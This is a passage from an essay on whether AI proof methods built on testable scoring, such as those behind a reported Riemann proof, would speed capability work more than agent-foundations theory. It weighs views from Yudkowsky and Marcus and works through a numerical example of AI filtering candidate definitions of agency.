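In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, his 2013 comparison has a new basis. The methods would speed up the dangerous work more than the theory, because developers can score a more capable model automatically, whereas nobody can score a definition of agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, questions whether the methods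 generalize at all. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (October 2026), he wrote that the results could be a step toward AGI, or just clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever".

Definitions can still be tested in part. A machine can search for counterexamples, like the series Abel used to expose the gap in Cauchy's theorem, and for absurd consequences. It can also check whether two independent definitions are equivalent, as Church's and Turing's were. Some researchers in agent foundations also want their theory to make testable predictions about current AI systems, but one critic says the field has persistently failed to produce any.

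How much such tests would help depends on how many bad definitions they reject. Suppose researchers must try 40 candidate definitions in turn, because the failure of each suggests the next. Working out the consequences of each takes three weeks, and deciding whether they match what people mean by agency takes another week, so the search lasts 160 weeks. If AI derives the consequences instantly, 40 weeks of judgment remain. If it can also reject nine in ten candidates by finding a contradiction or an absurd result, people judge only four, which takes four weeks.

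The definitions that survive would be those where human judgment is hardest to replace. One example is Church's definition of computability, which Gödel accepted only after Turing's analysis.
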